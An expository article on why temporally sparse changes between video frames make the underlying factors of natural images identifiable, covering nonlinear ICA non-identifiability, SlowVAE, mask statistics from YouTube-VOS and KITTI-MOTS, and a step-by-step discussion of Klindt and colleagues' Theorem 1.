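# Sparse changes over time as a way to identify the factors behind natural images

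## Factors of variation and why single images do not reveal them

Disentangled representation learning is a branch of machine learning that tries to recover, from raw data such as images, the few underlying quantities that produced the data. Two photographs of a ball on a table may differ in millions of pixel values, but most of the difference is due to where the ball lies, how large it appears, and where the light comes from. These quantities are called *factors of variation*, or factors for short. A program that worked with factors instead of pixels should be easier to interpret and might learn new tasks from fewer examples.

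A collection of unrelated images does not determine its factors, because many different lists of factors explain the images equally well. Adding more images of the same kind does not narrow the choice. Video may solve this problem. In *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding*, Klindt, Schott and colleagues (2020) proved that pairs of frames do determine the factors if each factor usually changes very little between frames and occasionally changes a lot.

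### A sprite with two factors

A simple example is a set of images that each show a sprite, here a small white square, somewhere on a black background. Two numbers describe each image, the square's horizontal position z₁ and its vertical position z₂. The *generator* g is the function that turns these numbers into pixels, x = g(z). A researcher who wants to recover the factors has only the images x and knows neither z nor g.

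A learning algorithm uses the images to build an encoder, a function that maps each image to two numbers. If one number tracks only horizontal position and the other tracks only vertical position, the encoding is a *disentangled representation*. If moving the square sideways changes both numbers, the encoding is entangled. An entangled encoding can still hold all the information in the image, but it lacks the match between each coordinate and a single factor. For example, the sum and difference of the two positions are enough to calculate both positions, but each depends on both. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, noted that the field has no single accepted formal definition of disentanglement, but took this match to be the key intuition.

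Whether any algorithm can find the disentangled encoding depends on *identifiability*. A statistical model is identifiable if different settings of its parameters always produce different distributions of data. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, give an example of a model that is not identifiable. A computer draws a number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is positive. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 and a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 4 both give heads about 69% of the time, so no estimation method can tell them apart, however many tosses it uses.

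For images, the unknowns are the generator and the factors. Identifiability then means that any model that matches the distribution of the images must recover the true factors, up to some stated ambiguity. Some ambiguity is harmless. The sprite images don't determine the order of the factors, or whether horizontal position increases to the left or to the right. Reordering the factors and flipping some of their signs is called a *signed permutation*, and recovering the factors up to a signed permutation is about the best result a proof can guarantee.

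### Linear mixtures and the Gaussian exception

The problem has a good solution for linear mixtures. *Independent component analysis* (ICA) methods recover source signals from mixtures, such as the voices of several speakers from several microphones. They assume that the sources are statistically independent and that each observed signal is a weighted sum of them, x = As, where A is an unknown invertible matrix. Darmois and Skitovich proved in the 1950s that non-Gaussian sources make this model identifiable, and a 1994 paper by Comon made the result widely known.

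Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, gives a full modern statement and proof. Suppose two matrices, each with its own set of independent, non-constant sources, yield the same x, and at most one source in one of the sets is Gaussian. Then the two matrices have the same columns up to order and scale. If every source has mean zero and variance one, only the order and signs of the columns are undetermined.

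Two uniformly distributed sources show why independence is enough here. Plotted against each other, they fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond, whose coordinates depend on each other because when one is at its maximum, the other must be zero. A test for independence could therefore reveal that the rotated coordinates are wrong.

The same argument works for other smooth densities. Write l₁ and l₂ for the log densities of two independent sources z₁ and z₂, and rotate by 45 degrees:

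y₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2,  y₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2.

If y₁ and y₂ are independent, their joint log density is a function of y₁ plus a function of y₂, so its mixed second derivative ∂²/∂y₁∂y₂ is zero everywhere. By the chain rule, that derivative equals ½[l₁″(z₁) − l₂″(z₂)], which is zero for all z₁ and z₂ only if l₁″ and l₂″ equal the same constant. A log density with a constant second derivative is quadratic, so z₁ and z₂ must both be Gaussian. This is the 45-degree case of a proof that Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti give for any mixing matrix.

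Gaussian sources are the exception, because ICA cannot separate them from one another. Two independent standard normals have the joint density (1/2π) exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin. Rotating (z₁, z₂) to (y₁, y₂) preserves that distance, so y₁ and y₂ have the same joint density and are again independent standard normals. The plot is a round cloud, with no corners to show the directions of the original axes. As Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja (2001) explain in *Independent Component Analysis*, a single Gaussian source does no harm, because it has no other Gaussian to mix with. If there are several, ICA still recovers all the non-Gaussian sources but leaves the Gaussian ones arbitrarily mixed with one another.

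### Why nonlinear generators defeat independence

Images depend nonlinearly on the sprite's position. Averaging a picture of the sprite at the left edge with one of it at the right edge gives two grey sprites, not one white sprite in the middle. If the generator can be any nonlinear function, non-Gaussianity no longer helps to identify the factors. A suitable nonlinear function can turn any continuous distribution into a standard Gaussian, which, as before, can be rotated without changing it.

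Suppose the sprite's two positions are independent, with distribution functions F₁ and F₂, so that Fᵢ(zᵢ) is the probability that factor i is at most zᵢ. Let Φ be the distribution function of a standard normal. The construction has four steps.

1. Replace each factor by uᵢ = Fᵢ(zᵢ). Both uᵢ are uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Set nᵢ = Φ⁻¹(uᵢ). Now n₁ and n₂ are independent standard normals.
3. Rotate (n₁, n₂) by 45 degrees to get (m₁, m₂), which are also independent standard normals.
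4. Go back to the original scale: ẑᵢ = Fᵢ⁻¹(Φ(mᵢ)).

The new factors ẑ₁ and ẑ₂ are independent, and each has the same distribution as the factor it replaces. The whole map ẑ = f(z) is invertible, so the generator ĝ(ẑ) = g(f⁻¹(ẑ)) produces the same image from ẑ that g produces from z.

Each new factor mixes the horizontal and vertical positions, so moving the sprite in either direction alone changes both factors. For example, if both positions are uniform between 0 and 1, a sprite in the centre, at (0.50, 0.50), has new factors (0.50, 0.50). Moving it right to (0.84, 0.50) changes the new factors to (0.76, 0.76), and moving it up from the centre to (0.50, 0.84) changes them to (0.24, 0.76).

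If the data are *i.i.d.* (independent and identically distributed), each image is a separate draw from one distribution, and the order of the images carries no information. The two models then assign the same probability to every possible data set. An encoding that is disentangled with respect to z is entangled with respect to ẑ, and the images cannot be used to tell which set of factors was real.

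In *Nonlinear independent component analysis* (1999), Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved that if the mixing function is unrestricted, there are always infinitely many solutions, and they showed how to construct whole families of them. Darmois had published a construction of this general kind in 1952, and Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti treat the later results as variations on it. Hyvärinen and Pajunen's method needs no rotation. Given two observed variables x₁ and x₂, it keeps x₁ and replaces x₂ with its conditional rank, the probability of a value no larger than the observed one given x₁. That rank is uniform for every value of x₁, so it is independent of x₁. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls the consequence absurd, because if independence were the only criterion, any observed variable could be taken for a true component. Applying a linear transformation to the data first gives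 yet another solution. Hyvärinen and Pajunen also showed that in two dimensions, the solution is unique up to a rotation if the mixing function is conformal (it preserves angles) and some further assumptions hold.

Locatello and colleagues proved a theorem specifically about disentanglement. If the joint density of d > 1 factors z is a product of one density per factor, then there are infinitely many invertible maps f, from the range of the factors onto itself, such that f(z) has the same distribution as z but every coordinate of f(z) depends on every factor (∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 almost everywhere, for all i and j). Their proof uses the four-step construction, with any orthogonal matrix that has no zero entries in place of the 45-degree rotation. Hyvärinen and Pajunen had already shown that independent components are not unique. The 2018 theorem adds that the alternatives can be completely entangled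 with the true factors. It covers only independent factors; Locatello and colleagues expected a similar result for dependent ones but did not prove it.

### What an added assumption has to do

Choosing g over ĝ because ĝ seems contrived may well be right, but that choice rests on a judgment about generators that does not come from the images. An *inductive bias* is an assumption of this sort, one that leads a learning method to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Some such assumption is unavoidable, since fit to i.i.d. images cannot separate z from ẑ. The assumption must also be true of the data. A method that prefers simple generators will reliably settle on some answer, but the answer is correct only if the real generator is simple in the same sense. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) makes both points, and adds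 that the theorem does not rule out success in practice, because real generators may have structure that a method can exploit.

One option is to restrict the generator. The restriction has to exclude both general sources of false solutions named in *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022), which are the Darmois construction and maps that preserve the distribution of the factors, such as f. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) states conditions on the generator's derivatives that rule out the false solutions constructed by rotating a Gaussian. The other option is to use time-ordered data instead of i.i.d. data, as Hyvärinen and Morioka did in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA* for signals whose statistics change over time.

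### Variational autoencoders and the mean correlation coefficient

Most attempts to disentangle images use a *variational autoencoder* (VAE), which consists of two neural networks. The encoder takes an image x and returns a normal distribution q(z|x) over factor values, with a mean and a variance for each coordinate. The decoder takes a sample from that distribution and tries to reproduce the image, so it plays the part of the generator. Training adjusts both networks to maximise, on average over the images,

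E_q[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

The expectation rewards accurate reconstruction. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. Here it penalises encodings that differ from a fixed prior p(z). After training, the encoder's mean usually serves as the representation.

The usual VAE prior is a standard normal with independent coordinates. Rotating this distribution leaves it unchanged, so it gives no reason to prefer one rotation of the factors over another. In 2018 Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six VAE variants and seven image data sets with known factors. The random seed and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the researchers could not tell good runs from bad ones without the true factors. Klindt and colleagues kept the VAE but extended its prior to pairs of frames, with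 a Laplace distribution on the change in the factors between them. They call this model SlowVAE.

One common score for such models is the *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC), which requires test images with known factors. It uses the absolute correlation between every true factor and every learned coordinate. Each factor is matched with a different coordinate so that the total correlation is as high as possible, and the MCC is the average over the matches. Recovery up to a signed permutation scores 100%, but a model can score 70% on two factors without disentangling them at all. Rotating two standard normals by 45 degrees mixes them as thoroughly as possible, yet each resulting coordinate still has an absolute correlation of 1/√2 with an original factor, which gives an MCC of 71%. With four factors mixed in equal parts, the MCC is 50%.

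### One-factor changes and sparse transitions

Shuffling the frames of a video keeps every image but removes the information about which frames were consecutive. That information matters because f preserves the distribution of the factors at a single moment but need not preserve the distribution of their *transitions*, the changes between two frames. The sprite's sideways move from (0.50, 0.50) to (0.84, 0.50) changed both of the new factors. If sprites mostly move along one axis at a time, transitions can therefore distinguish z from ẑ.

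Researchers have turned this into quite different assumptions. A *one-factor change* is a transition in which one factor changes and all the others stay exactly the same. Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, describe earlier methods that relied on groups of images that differ in this way. They allowed several factors to change, as long as at least one stayed exactly fixed. With such pairs, they reliably learned disentangled representations on several benchmarks where training on single images had been erratic.

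Klindt and colleagues assume *sparse transitions*, in which the change in each factor is drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution. Every factor may change in every pair, usually by very little and occasionally by a lot. They model the change Δ in each factor, independently of the others, with a *generalized Laplace distribution*, whose density is proportional to exp(−λ|Δ|^α). Setting α = 2 gives a Gaussian and α = 1 a Laplace distribution. Smaller values of α give a sharper peak at zero and heavier tails. Their theorem requires α < 2.

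The table lists five transitions of the sprite, in arbitrary units of length. The last column gives each transition's density under a Laplace distribution with λ = 1 for both factors, divided by the density of no movement.

| Horizontal change | Vertical change | One-factor change? | Relative density, sparse model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.00 | 0 | yes | 0.018 |
| 4.00 | 0.10 | no | 0.017 |
| 0.10 | −0.20 | no | 0.74 |
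| 2.83 | 2.83 | no | 0.0035 |
| 4.00 | −3.00 | no | 0.0009 |

A viewer could hardly distinguish the slide of (4.00, 0) from the slide of (4.00, 0.10), and their densities under the sparse model are almost equal, but only the first is a one-factor change. A strict one-factor change has probability zero under the sparse model, because a continuous distribution gives zero probability to a change of exactly zero. So neither assumption is a special case of the other. The sparse assumption is weaker in the respect that matters most for real footage, since it allows a slight drift in every factor, but it requires the distribution of the changes to have a particular shape.

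The move (4.00, 0) along an axis and the move (2.83, 2.83) along a diagonal cover the same distance, but the Laplace density is about five times as high for the first. A Gaussian density depends only on the distance, so it would be the same for both moves, and a 45-degree rotation of the factors would again be undetectable.

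## How objects in natural video change between frames

The sparse model suits real footage only if real objects have sparse transitions. In 2020, Klindt and colleagues checked whether they do, using two video collections that come with *masks*, which mark the pixels belonging to each object. They computed the area of each mask and the horizontal and vertical position of its centre of mass. The differences in these values between consecutive masks of the same object are a sample of transitions.

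YouTube-VOS is a collection of YouTube clips that covers many kinds of objects. The researchers used an edition with 131,000 masks of 4,883 objects in 2,883 videos. Its annotators marked every fifth frame of 30-frame-per-second video, so consecutive masks are a sixth of a second apart. KITTI-MOTS consists of street scenes, many filmed from a car, and the researchers used only the pedestrians. It has masks for every frame, at 14 to 30 frames per second, and the average gap between masks is 0.05 seconds.

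Klindt and colleagues shrank each frame to a height of 64 pixels and cut it into overlapping square windows, three per frame for YouTube-VOS and six for KITTI-MOTS. This gave them 234,652 pairs of masks from YouTube-VOS and 82,506 from KITTI-MOTS. Because the windows overlap, the same movement can appear in several pairs, so there are fewer separate movements than pairs. The choice of windows seems to matter little, though, since the statistics hardly changed when the researchers cut two windows from each KITTI-MOTS frame instead of six.

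### Heavy tails in position and size

The researchers fitted a generalized Laplace distribution to each set of changes. They also calculated the *kurtosis*, a common measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the deviation from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. It is 3 for every Gaussian and 6 for every Laplace distribution.

| Data set | Change in | Fitted α | Measured kurtosis | Kurtosis implied by α |
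|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube-VOS | horizontal position | 0.52 | 40.0 | 23 |
| YouTube-VOS | vertical position | 0.55 | 35.6 | 20 |
| YouTube-VOS | area | 0.44 | 76.5 | 36 |
| KITTI-MOTS | horizontal position | 0.59 | 38.5 | 16 |
| KITTI-MOTS | vertical position | 0.69 | 65.4 | 11 |
| KITTI-MOTS | area | 0.45 | 68.9 | 34 |

All six values of α are well below 1, so the changes are sparser than a Laplace distribution and much sparser than a Gaussian. With α = 0.52, half of all changes are smaller than 0.27 standard deviations, and about 2% are larger than three standard deviations. For a Gaussian, half are smaller than 0.67 standard deviations, and only 0.3% are larger than three.

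Some software subtracts 3 from the kurtosis, so that a Gaussian has a value of zero, and reports the result as *excess kurtosis*. Klindt and colleagues do not state which version they used, but the choice makes little difference for values between 35 and 77.

Heavy-tailed distributions also have higher likelihoods. For horizontal movement in YouTube-VOS, the best-fitting Gaussian, Laplace and generalized Laplace distributions have log-likelihoods of −564,000, −474,000 and −450,000 respectively (higher is better). The generalized family includes the other two, so it can never fit worse, but a gain of 24,000 over the Laplace is far more than one extra parameter would give by chance. The order is the same for all six sets of changes, and in each, about three quarters or more of the total improvement comes from replacing the Gaussian with a Laplace. SlowVAE uses the Laplace (α = 1) because the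 mathematics is simpler, and this choice appears to lose only a minor part of the improvement in fit.

The most extreme changes are larger or more common than even the fitted generalized Laplace distributions predict. The kurtosis of a generalized Laplace distribution depends only on α and equals Γ(5/α)Γ(1/α)/Γ(3/α)², where Γ is the gamma function. The last column of the table gives this value for each fitted α. The measured kurtosis is higher in every row, and for vertical movement in KITTI-MOTS it is almost six times as high. Some of the extreme changes may come from occlusion rather than movement. If a pedestrian walks behind a parked car, the mask loses its lower half and its centre jumps upwards, although the pedestrian has stayed on the ground.

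### What the masks leave out

An object's position and area are only some of the many quantities that determine what a frame looks like. Klindt and colleagues had no clear way to estimate an object's orientation from its mask, and a mask contains no information about colour, texture or lighting. In the thesis *Towards Disentangled Representation Learning in Practice* (2024), co-author Sharma acknowledges that the model assumes all factors change sparsely, but the evidence covers only position and scale. Sharma saw no scalable way to check the assumption for more factors, because someone would first have to label them.

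The measurements also describe changes in the flat image rather than movements in three dimensions, because KITTI-MOTS masks come without depth data. This matters most for area. If two pedestrians each come 10% closer to the camera, both masks grow by 23%, but a mask of 1,000 pixels gains 235 pixels and a mask of 50 gains only 12. Pooling near and distant pedestrians would therefore make the tails heavier even if everyone walked at the same pace. This may partly explain why area has the lowest α in both data sets. Taking the logarithm of the area would remove the effect.

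Changes that are sparse at one frame rate may not be sparse at a lower one, because an object's movement over a longer gap is the sum of more small steps, and the sum of many independent steps tends towards a Gaussian. Klindt and colleagues tried several longer gaps for KITTI-MOTS, and α stayed below 1 at all of them. The gap between frames in YouTube-VOS is about three times as long as in KITTI-MOTS, yet its values of α are lower, so frame rate alone cannot explain the difference between the two collections. YouTube-VOS also has far more varied objects and scenes.

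### Motion of the camera and motion of objects

Part of the movement in a video comes from the camera. Roth and Black (2006) isolated this part in *On the Spatial Statistics of Optical Flow*. Optical flow is the movement of each point in an image from one frame to the next. Roth and Black recovered the camera's movements from 67 clips, filmed by hand or from a car, and applied them to three-dimensional scans of static scenes. In the resulting 800 flow fields, vertical velocities roughly followed a Laplace distribution, and horizontal velocities had a slightly broader one.

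The heavy tails came from changes in the camera's position rather than its rotation. When a camera moves sideways, nearby points shift much further across the image than distant ones, so a single camera movement produces both small and large velocities. Nothing in these scenes moved on its own, so image motion can be heavy-tailed even without objects that alternate between rest and sudden movement.

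Forward camera movement also makes the distribution lopsided. Roth and Black found that it caused more downward than upward motion, because most of the image lies below the point the camera is heading towards. *Imposing Consistency for Optical Flow Estimation* (2022) reports a similar asymmetry in driving footage from KITTI. It also finds a larger spread of displacements there than in three other data sets, possibly because KITTI has a lower frame rate. A generalized Laplace distribution is symmetric, so it cannot represent this asymmetry. For the pedestrian masks, at least, the mean vertical change is only about 4% of a standard deviation.

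More recent measurements exclude the camera's motion instead. *A dynamic scale-mixture model of motion in natural scenes* uses 15 films of flowing water, plants in the wind and groups of animals, all shot with a fixed camera at 60 frames per second. An algorithm tracked 8,192 points in each film for about a second. The distribution of velocities again had a sharp peak and long tails, which were heavier for animals and plants than for water. The true tails are, if anything, heavier than measured, because tracking leads to an underestimate of the kurtosis. Heavy tails thus appear with both moving cameras and moving objects, at frame rates from 6 to 60 per second.

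### Why heavy tails do not mean that few factors change

α and kurtosis describe each factor separately, so they don't show whether large changes in different factors occur in the same pair of frames or in different pairs. This means they can't establish that only a few factors change at a time. Klindt and colleagues write, however, that a sparse prior would "intuitively" allow sharp changes in some factors while most others remain unchanged. *Learning Temporally Causal Latent Processes from General Temporal Data* (2021) justifies its own sparse prior in much the same way, by appealing to the statistics of natural video.

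An invented example, which does not come from any of these studies, shows how much depends on this. Suppose an object rests in 90% of frame pairs. In the other 10% it takes a random step, whose horizontal and vertical parts are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance σ². The horizontal change Δ then has

E[Δ²] = 0.1σ²,  E[Δ⁴] = 0.1 × 3σ⁴,

and its kurtosis is 0.3σ⁴/(0.1σ²)² = 3/0.1 = 30. The vertical change has the same kurtosis. This is not far below the values that Klindt and colleagues measured for position in YouTube-VOS.

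Whenever the object moves, its horizontal and vertical positions both change. Rotating the axes changes neither the distribution of the Gaussian steps nor the periods of rest, so coordinates turned by 45 degrees also have a kurtosis of 30. The sparsity of the changes therefore gives no basis for choosing the true coordinates over the rotated ones, however heavy the tails are.

Now suppose the horizontal and vertical positions change independently, each with a probability of 10%, and the steps have the same sizes as before. Each coordinate has the same distribution as in the first example, but the joint distribution is different.

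| | Coordinates change together | Coordinates change independently |
|---|---|---|
| Kurtosis of each coordinate | 30 | 30 |
| Neither coordinate changes | 90% | 81% |
| Exactly one coordinate changes | 0% | 18% |
| Both coordinates change | 10% | 1% |
| Kurtosis after a 45-degree rotation | 30 | 16.5 |
| Correlation between squared changes | 0.31 | 0 |

With independent changes, rotating the coordinates lowers the kurtosis from 30 to 16.5, because each new coordinate is a sum of two independent quantities, and such sums have lighter tails. A learning method could therefore find the true axes by looking for the coordinates with the heaviest tails. This works because the factors change independently of one another, as the theorem of Klindt and colleagues assumes.

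### Changes in position and size often coincide

Natural motion can come close to the case in which the coordinates change together. In the fixed-camera film of bees, the joint distribution of horizontal and vertical velocity is almost circular. Pairing each horizontal velocity with an unrelated vertical one turns the circle into a diamond. *A dynamic scale-mixture model of motion in natural scenes* explains that this reveals a dependence because only Gaussian velocities can be both independent and circularly distributed. The two velocities are uncorrelated, but the vertical one varies more widely when the horizontal one is larger.

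The other films gave similar results, except that the circle became an ellipse where there was more movement in one direction than in the other. An ellipse singles out two axes because the speeds along them differ, not because of heavy tails.

The model that fits these films multiplies a Gaussian velocity by a random scale shared by both coordinates. The rest-or-move example has the same structure, with a scale of either 0 or 1. In real scenes, distance is one source of a shared scale. A bee flying at a constant speed crosses the image faster when it is close to the camera, whichever way it is going.

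The masks also show that changes in different factors are dependent. Klindt and colleagues plotted the changes in two factors against each other and compared the result with shuffled data. If the changes were independent and α were about 0.5, large changes in both factors at once would be rare, so lines of equal density would form a four-pointed star with its points on the axes. In both video collections, the real data have extra density along the diagonals, where both factors change. Sharma describes this pattern as a correlation between the sizes of the changes in position and scale.

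Perspective is a likely cause. Suppose a pedestrian is 10 metres ahead of the camera and one metre to the right of its line of sight. If the pedestrian comes a metre closer, the mask's distance from the centre of the image grows by 11% and its area by 23%. A pedestrian on the left would drift left, with the same increase in area. Large changes in area therefore accompany large horizontal changes in either direction, which adds density along both diagonals. Cropping may also contribute, because an object that slides past the edge of a window loses visible area while the centre of its mask moves.

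But extra density along the diagonals does not make the distribution round. Pedestrians and cars often travel sideways across the image, so horizontal movement could still stand out from diagonal movement. Measuring the kurtosis of the same changes in rotated coordinates would be one way to check. If it fell clearly, as it does from 30 to 16.5 in the example, the axes would be recognisable despite the dependence.

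## The proof that sparse transitions identify the factors

The theorem of Klindt and colleagues assumes that each factor changes independently of the others. Under this assumption, a learned model whose axes don't match the factors gives some changes too much probability and others too little, unless the changes are Gaussian.

### One move in two sets of axes

Suppose the sprite moves one unit to the right. The change in the true factors is (1, 0). In axes rotated by 45 degrees, the same move is (0.71, 0.71). Under the generalized Laplace model, the density of a change Δ is proportional to exp(−λS), where

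S(Δ) = |Δ₁|^α + |Δ₂|^α.

A larger S means a less likely move. The move (1, 0) has an S of 1 for any α, while (0.71, 0.71) has an S of 2^(1 − α/2), which equals 1 only if α = 2.

| α | S for (1, 0) | S for (0.71, 0.71) | Density of (0.71, 0.71) relative to (1, 0), with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.68 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.34 |

With α = 1, a model that uses the rotated axes gives the sideways move only 66% of its true density. A diagonal move of the same length is (0.71, 0.71) in the true axes but (0, 1) in the rotated ones, so the model gives it about 150% of its true density. The model would therefore generate too many diagonal moves and too few horizontal and vertical ones, and a large enough sample of image pairs would reveal the mistake.

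With α = 3 the errors are reversed, so the rotated model generates too many horizontal and vertical moves.

### The model and Theorem 1

Write z₀ for the factors in the first frame of a pair and z₁ for those in the second. In the model of Klindt and colleagues, the d coordinates of z₀ are independent standard normals. Each factor then changes by an independent amount Δᵢ = z₁ᵢ − z₀ᵢ, with density

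p(Δᵢ) = αλ^(1/α) / (2Γ(1/α)) · exp(−λ|Δᵢ|^α),

where α and λ are the same for every factor. (The paper has λ instead of λ^(1/α) in the constant, which is correct only if α or λ is 1. The constant cancels in the proof, so the slip does no harm.) The generator turns the two sets of factors into a pair of images, x₀ = g(z₀) and x₁ = g(z₁).

Theorem 1 compares the true generator g* with a learned generator g that has its own d factors. It has three conditions:

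- Both generators are injective, which means that different factor values never give the same image, and both are differentiable almost everywhere.
- The factors of both models follow the distribution above, with the same λ and the same α, and α is less than 2.
- Both models produce the same distribution of image pairs.

It follows that g = g* ∘ σ, where σ is a signed permutation. For the sprite, this leaves eight possible encodings, because the two factors can come in either order and each can have either sign. The theorem guarantees that any method that reaches an exact match has found the true factors, but it doesn't give a method for finding g.

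### The proof step by step

The map h = (g*)⁻¹ ∘ g takes learned factor values to the true factor values of the same image. The goal of the proof is to show that h is a signed permutation.

Because both models produce the same image pairs, (h(z₀), h(z₁)) must have the same distribution as (z₀, z₁). The map h must also reach every part of the factor space, because if it missed a region, the true model would produce images from that region and the learned model would not.

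The next step turns this condition into an equation. Let J(z) be the Jacobian of h, the matrix of its partial derivatives at z. Near z, h multiplies volumes by |det J(z)| and so divides densities by the same number. Write φ for the density of the first frame's factors and q for the density of a transition. For the first frame,

φ(z) = φ(h(z)) · |det J(z)| at every point z,

and for the second frame given the first,

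q(z₁ − z₀) = q(h(z₁) − h(z₀)) · |det J(z₁)|.

The equation for φ holds at every point, so it also holds at z₁, where it gives the value of |det J(z₁)|. Substituting this value and taking logarithms gives

λ[S(h(z₁) − h(z₀)) − S(z₁ − z₀)] = ½[‖h(z₁)‖² − ‖z₁‖²],

where ‖z‖ is the ordinary length of z and S now adds up all d factors.

When the two frames are equal, z₀ = z₁, both changes are zero, so the left side is zero and ‖h(z₁)‖ = ‖z₁‖. The map h therefore preserves every point's distance from the origin, so φ(h(z)) = φ(z), and hence |det J| = 1 everywhere.

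Since the right side is zero for every z₁, the left side must also be zero for every pair of points, including pairs that are far apart. So h preserves S, meaning that the value of S for the difference between two points is the same before and after applying h. Klindt and colleagues call this preserving α-distances. They then use the Mazur–Ulam theorem of 1932, by which any distance-preserving map from one normed space onto another is affine (a linear map plus a constant shift). Here the shift is zero, because h preserves length and so keeps the origin fixed.

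It remains to show that the linear map is a signed permutation. Column k of J contains the changes in the true factors when learned factor k increases by one unit and the others stay fixed. That move has S = 1, so the absolute values in each column, raised to the power α, must add up to 1:

|J₁ₖ|^α + … + |J_dₖ|^α = 1.

No entry can be larger than 1 in absolute value. Squaring a number between 0 and 1 gives less than raising it to a power α below 2, so the squares in each column add up to at most 1, and the column's length is therefore at most 1. The length is exactly 1 only if one entry is 1 or −1 and all the others are zero, which means the column lies along an axis.

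By Hadamard's inequality, the absolute value of a matrix's determinant is at most the product of the lengths of its columns, just as a box with edges of given lengths has its greatest volume when the edges are perpendicular. Since |det J| = 1 and no column is longer than 1, every column must have length 1. Each column therefore has only one nonzero entry, which is ±1. No two columns can have their nonzero entries in the same row, because the determinant would then be zero, so J is a signed permutation matrix.

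With two factors and α = 1, the absolute values in each column must add up to 1. A 45-degree rotation, with columns (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), breaks this rule. Shrinking the columns to (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5) satisfies it but lowers the determinant to 0.5, so the map would squeeze the factors into half the area.

### Continuity and values of α below 1

Two steps of this proof need more care. One sets the two frames equal, z₀ = z₁. Such pairs have probability zero, and two models with the same distribution can have densities that differ on a set of probability zero. The step is valid if h is continuous. Klindt and colleagues use continuity in the proof, but their theorem requires only that h be differentiable almost everywhere, which allows jumps.

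A short argument that is not in the paper closes most of this gap. Swapping z₀ and z₁ leaves the left side of the logarithmic equation unchanged, so it must leave the right side unchanged too. The difference ‖h(z)‖² − ‖z‖² is therefore the same constant for almost all z. Since h(z) has the same distribution as z, the difference averages to zero, so the constant is zero. The theorem's conclusion then holds for all images except a set of probability zero. Without continuity, no stronger result is possible, because swapping the images that a generator assigns to two individual points does not change the pair distribution.

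The other problem is in the affine step, which uses the Mazur–Ulam theorem. The theorem is about norms, which must satisfy the triangle inequality and double when a vector is doubled. If α is at least 1, S^(1/α) is a norm and h preserves it, so the theorem applies. If α is less than 1, S^(1/α) is not a norm. With α = 0.5, for example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have S^(1/α) = 1, but their sum (1, 1) has (1 + 1)² = 4, which is more than 1 + 1. S itself satisfies the triangle inequality, but it is not a norm either, because doubling a vector multiplies S by only 1.41. The values of α for real video were all below 1, so the proof as Klindt and colleagues wrote it does not cover the range that matters most.

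The conclusion is still correct. *On maps which preserve equality of distance in F∗-spaces* (Tan, 2007) cites a 1953 theorem by Charzyński that extends the Mazur–Ulam result to finite-dimensional F-spaces. An F-space has a distance that satisfies the triangle inequality but need not double when vectors double. S is such a distance for α up to 1, so h is affine in that range as well.

There is also a more elementary argument, which does not come from any of these papers. It requires h to be continuously differentiable but avoids the affine step. Take any point z and move a small distance ε along learned factor k. Because h preserves S,

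Σᵢ |hᵢ(z + εeₖ) − hᵢ(z)|^α = ε^α,

where eₖ is the unit vector along factor k. Dividing by ε^α and letting ε go to zero gives

Σᵢ |∂hᵢ/∂zₖ|^α = 1 at the point z.

This and |det J(z)| = 1 are all we need to apply Hadamard's inequality, so J(z) is a signed permutation matrix at every point. Any two distinct signed permutation matrices of the same size differ by at least 1 in some entry, so a continuous J cannot switch from one to another. J is therefore the same everywhere, and h is affine.

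Networks with kinks, such as those built from rectified linear units, may give an h that is not continuously differentiable. Charzyński's theorem covers those cases because it does not require h to be smooth.

### What each assumption contributes

The assumption that the first frame is Gaussian is needed for less than the proof suggests. If h is continuously differentiable, setting z₀ = z₁ in the equation for q gives q(0) = q(0) · |det J(z₁)|, so |det J(z₁)| = 1 whatever the distribution of the first frame, provided its density is positive everywhere. Preservation of S follows. The Gaussian is needed only to rule out a shift, since adding a constant to every factor does not affect the changes between frames.

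Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio (2021) reached a matching result by a different method in *Properties from Mechanisms*. They allow the first frame to have any known distribution and recover the factors up to order, signs and an offset.

The model unrealistically assumes that the factors spread out over time. With α = 1 and λ = 1, each change has a variance of 2, so a factor's variance grows from 1 in the first frame to 3 in the second. In a long video, the second frame of one pair can be the first frame of the next, so first and second frames should have the same distribution. The mismatch is small if the changes are small. With λ = 10, the variance grows only from 1 to 1.02.

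**Known α and λ.** Theorem 1 gives the learned model the correct values in advance. If h is continuously differentiable, an exact match makes this unnecessary, by another argument that is not in the paper. Suppose the learned model has the values α′ and λ′. Setting the frames equal now shows that |det J| is constant. The equation for φ then makes ‖h(z)‖² − ‖z‖² constant, and that constant must be zero because h(z) and z have the same distribution. So |det J| = 1 as before, and the two log densities must agree for every transition. For a small move of length ε along one learned factor, this means

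λ′ε^α′ ≈ λcε^α,

where c is a positive number that does not depend on ε. As ε shrinks, the two sides can stay equal only if α′ = α. The peaks of the two densities then have the same height only if λ′ = λ.

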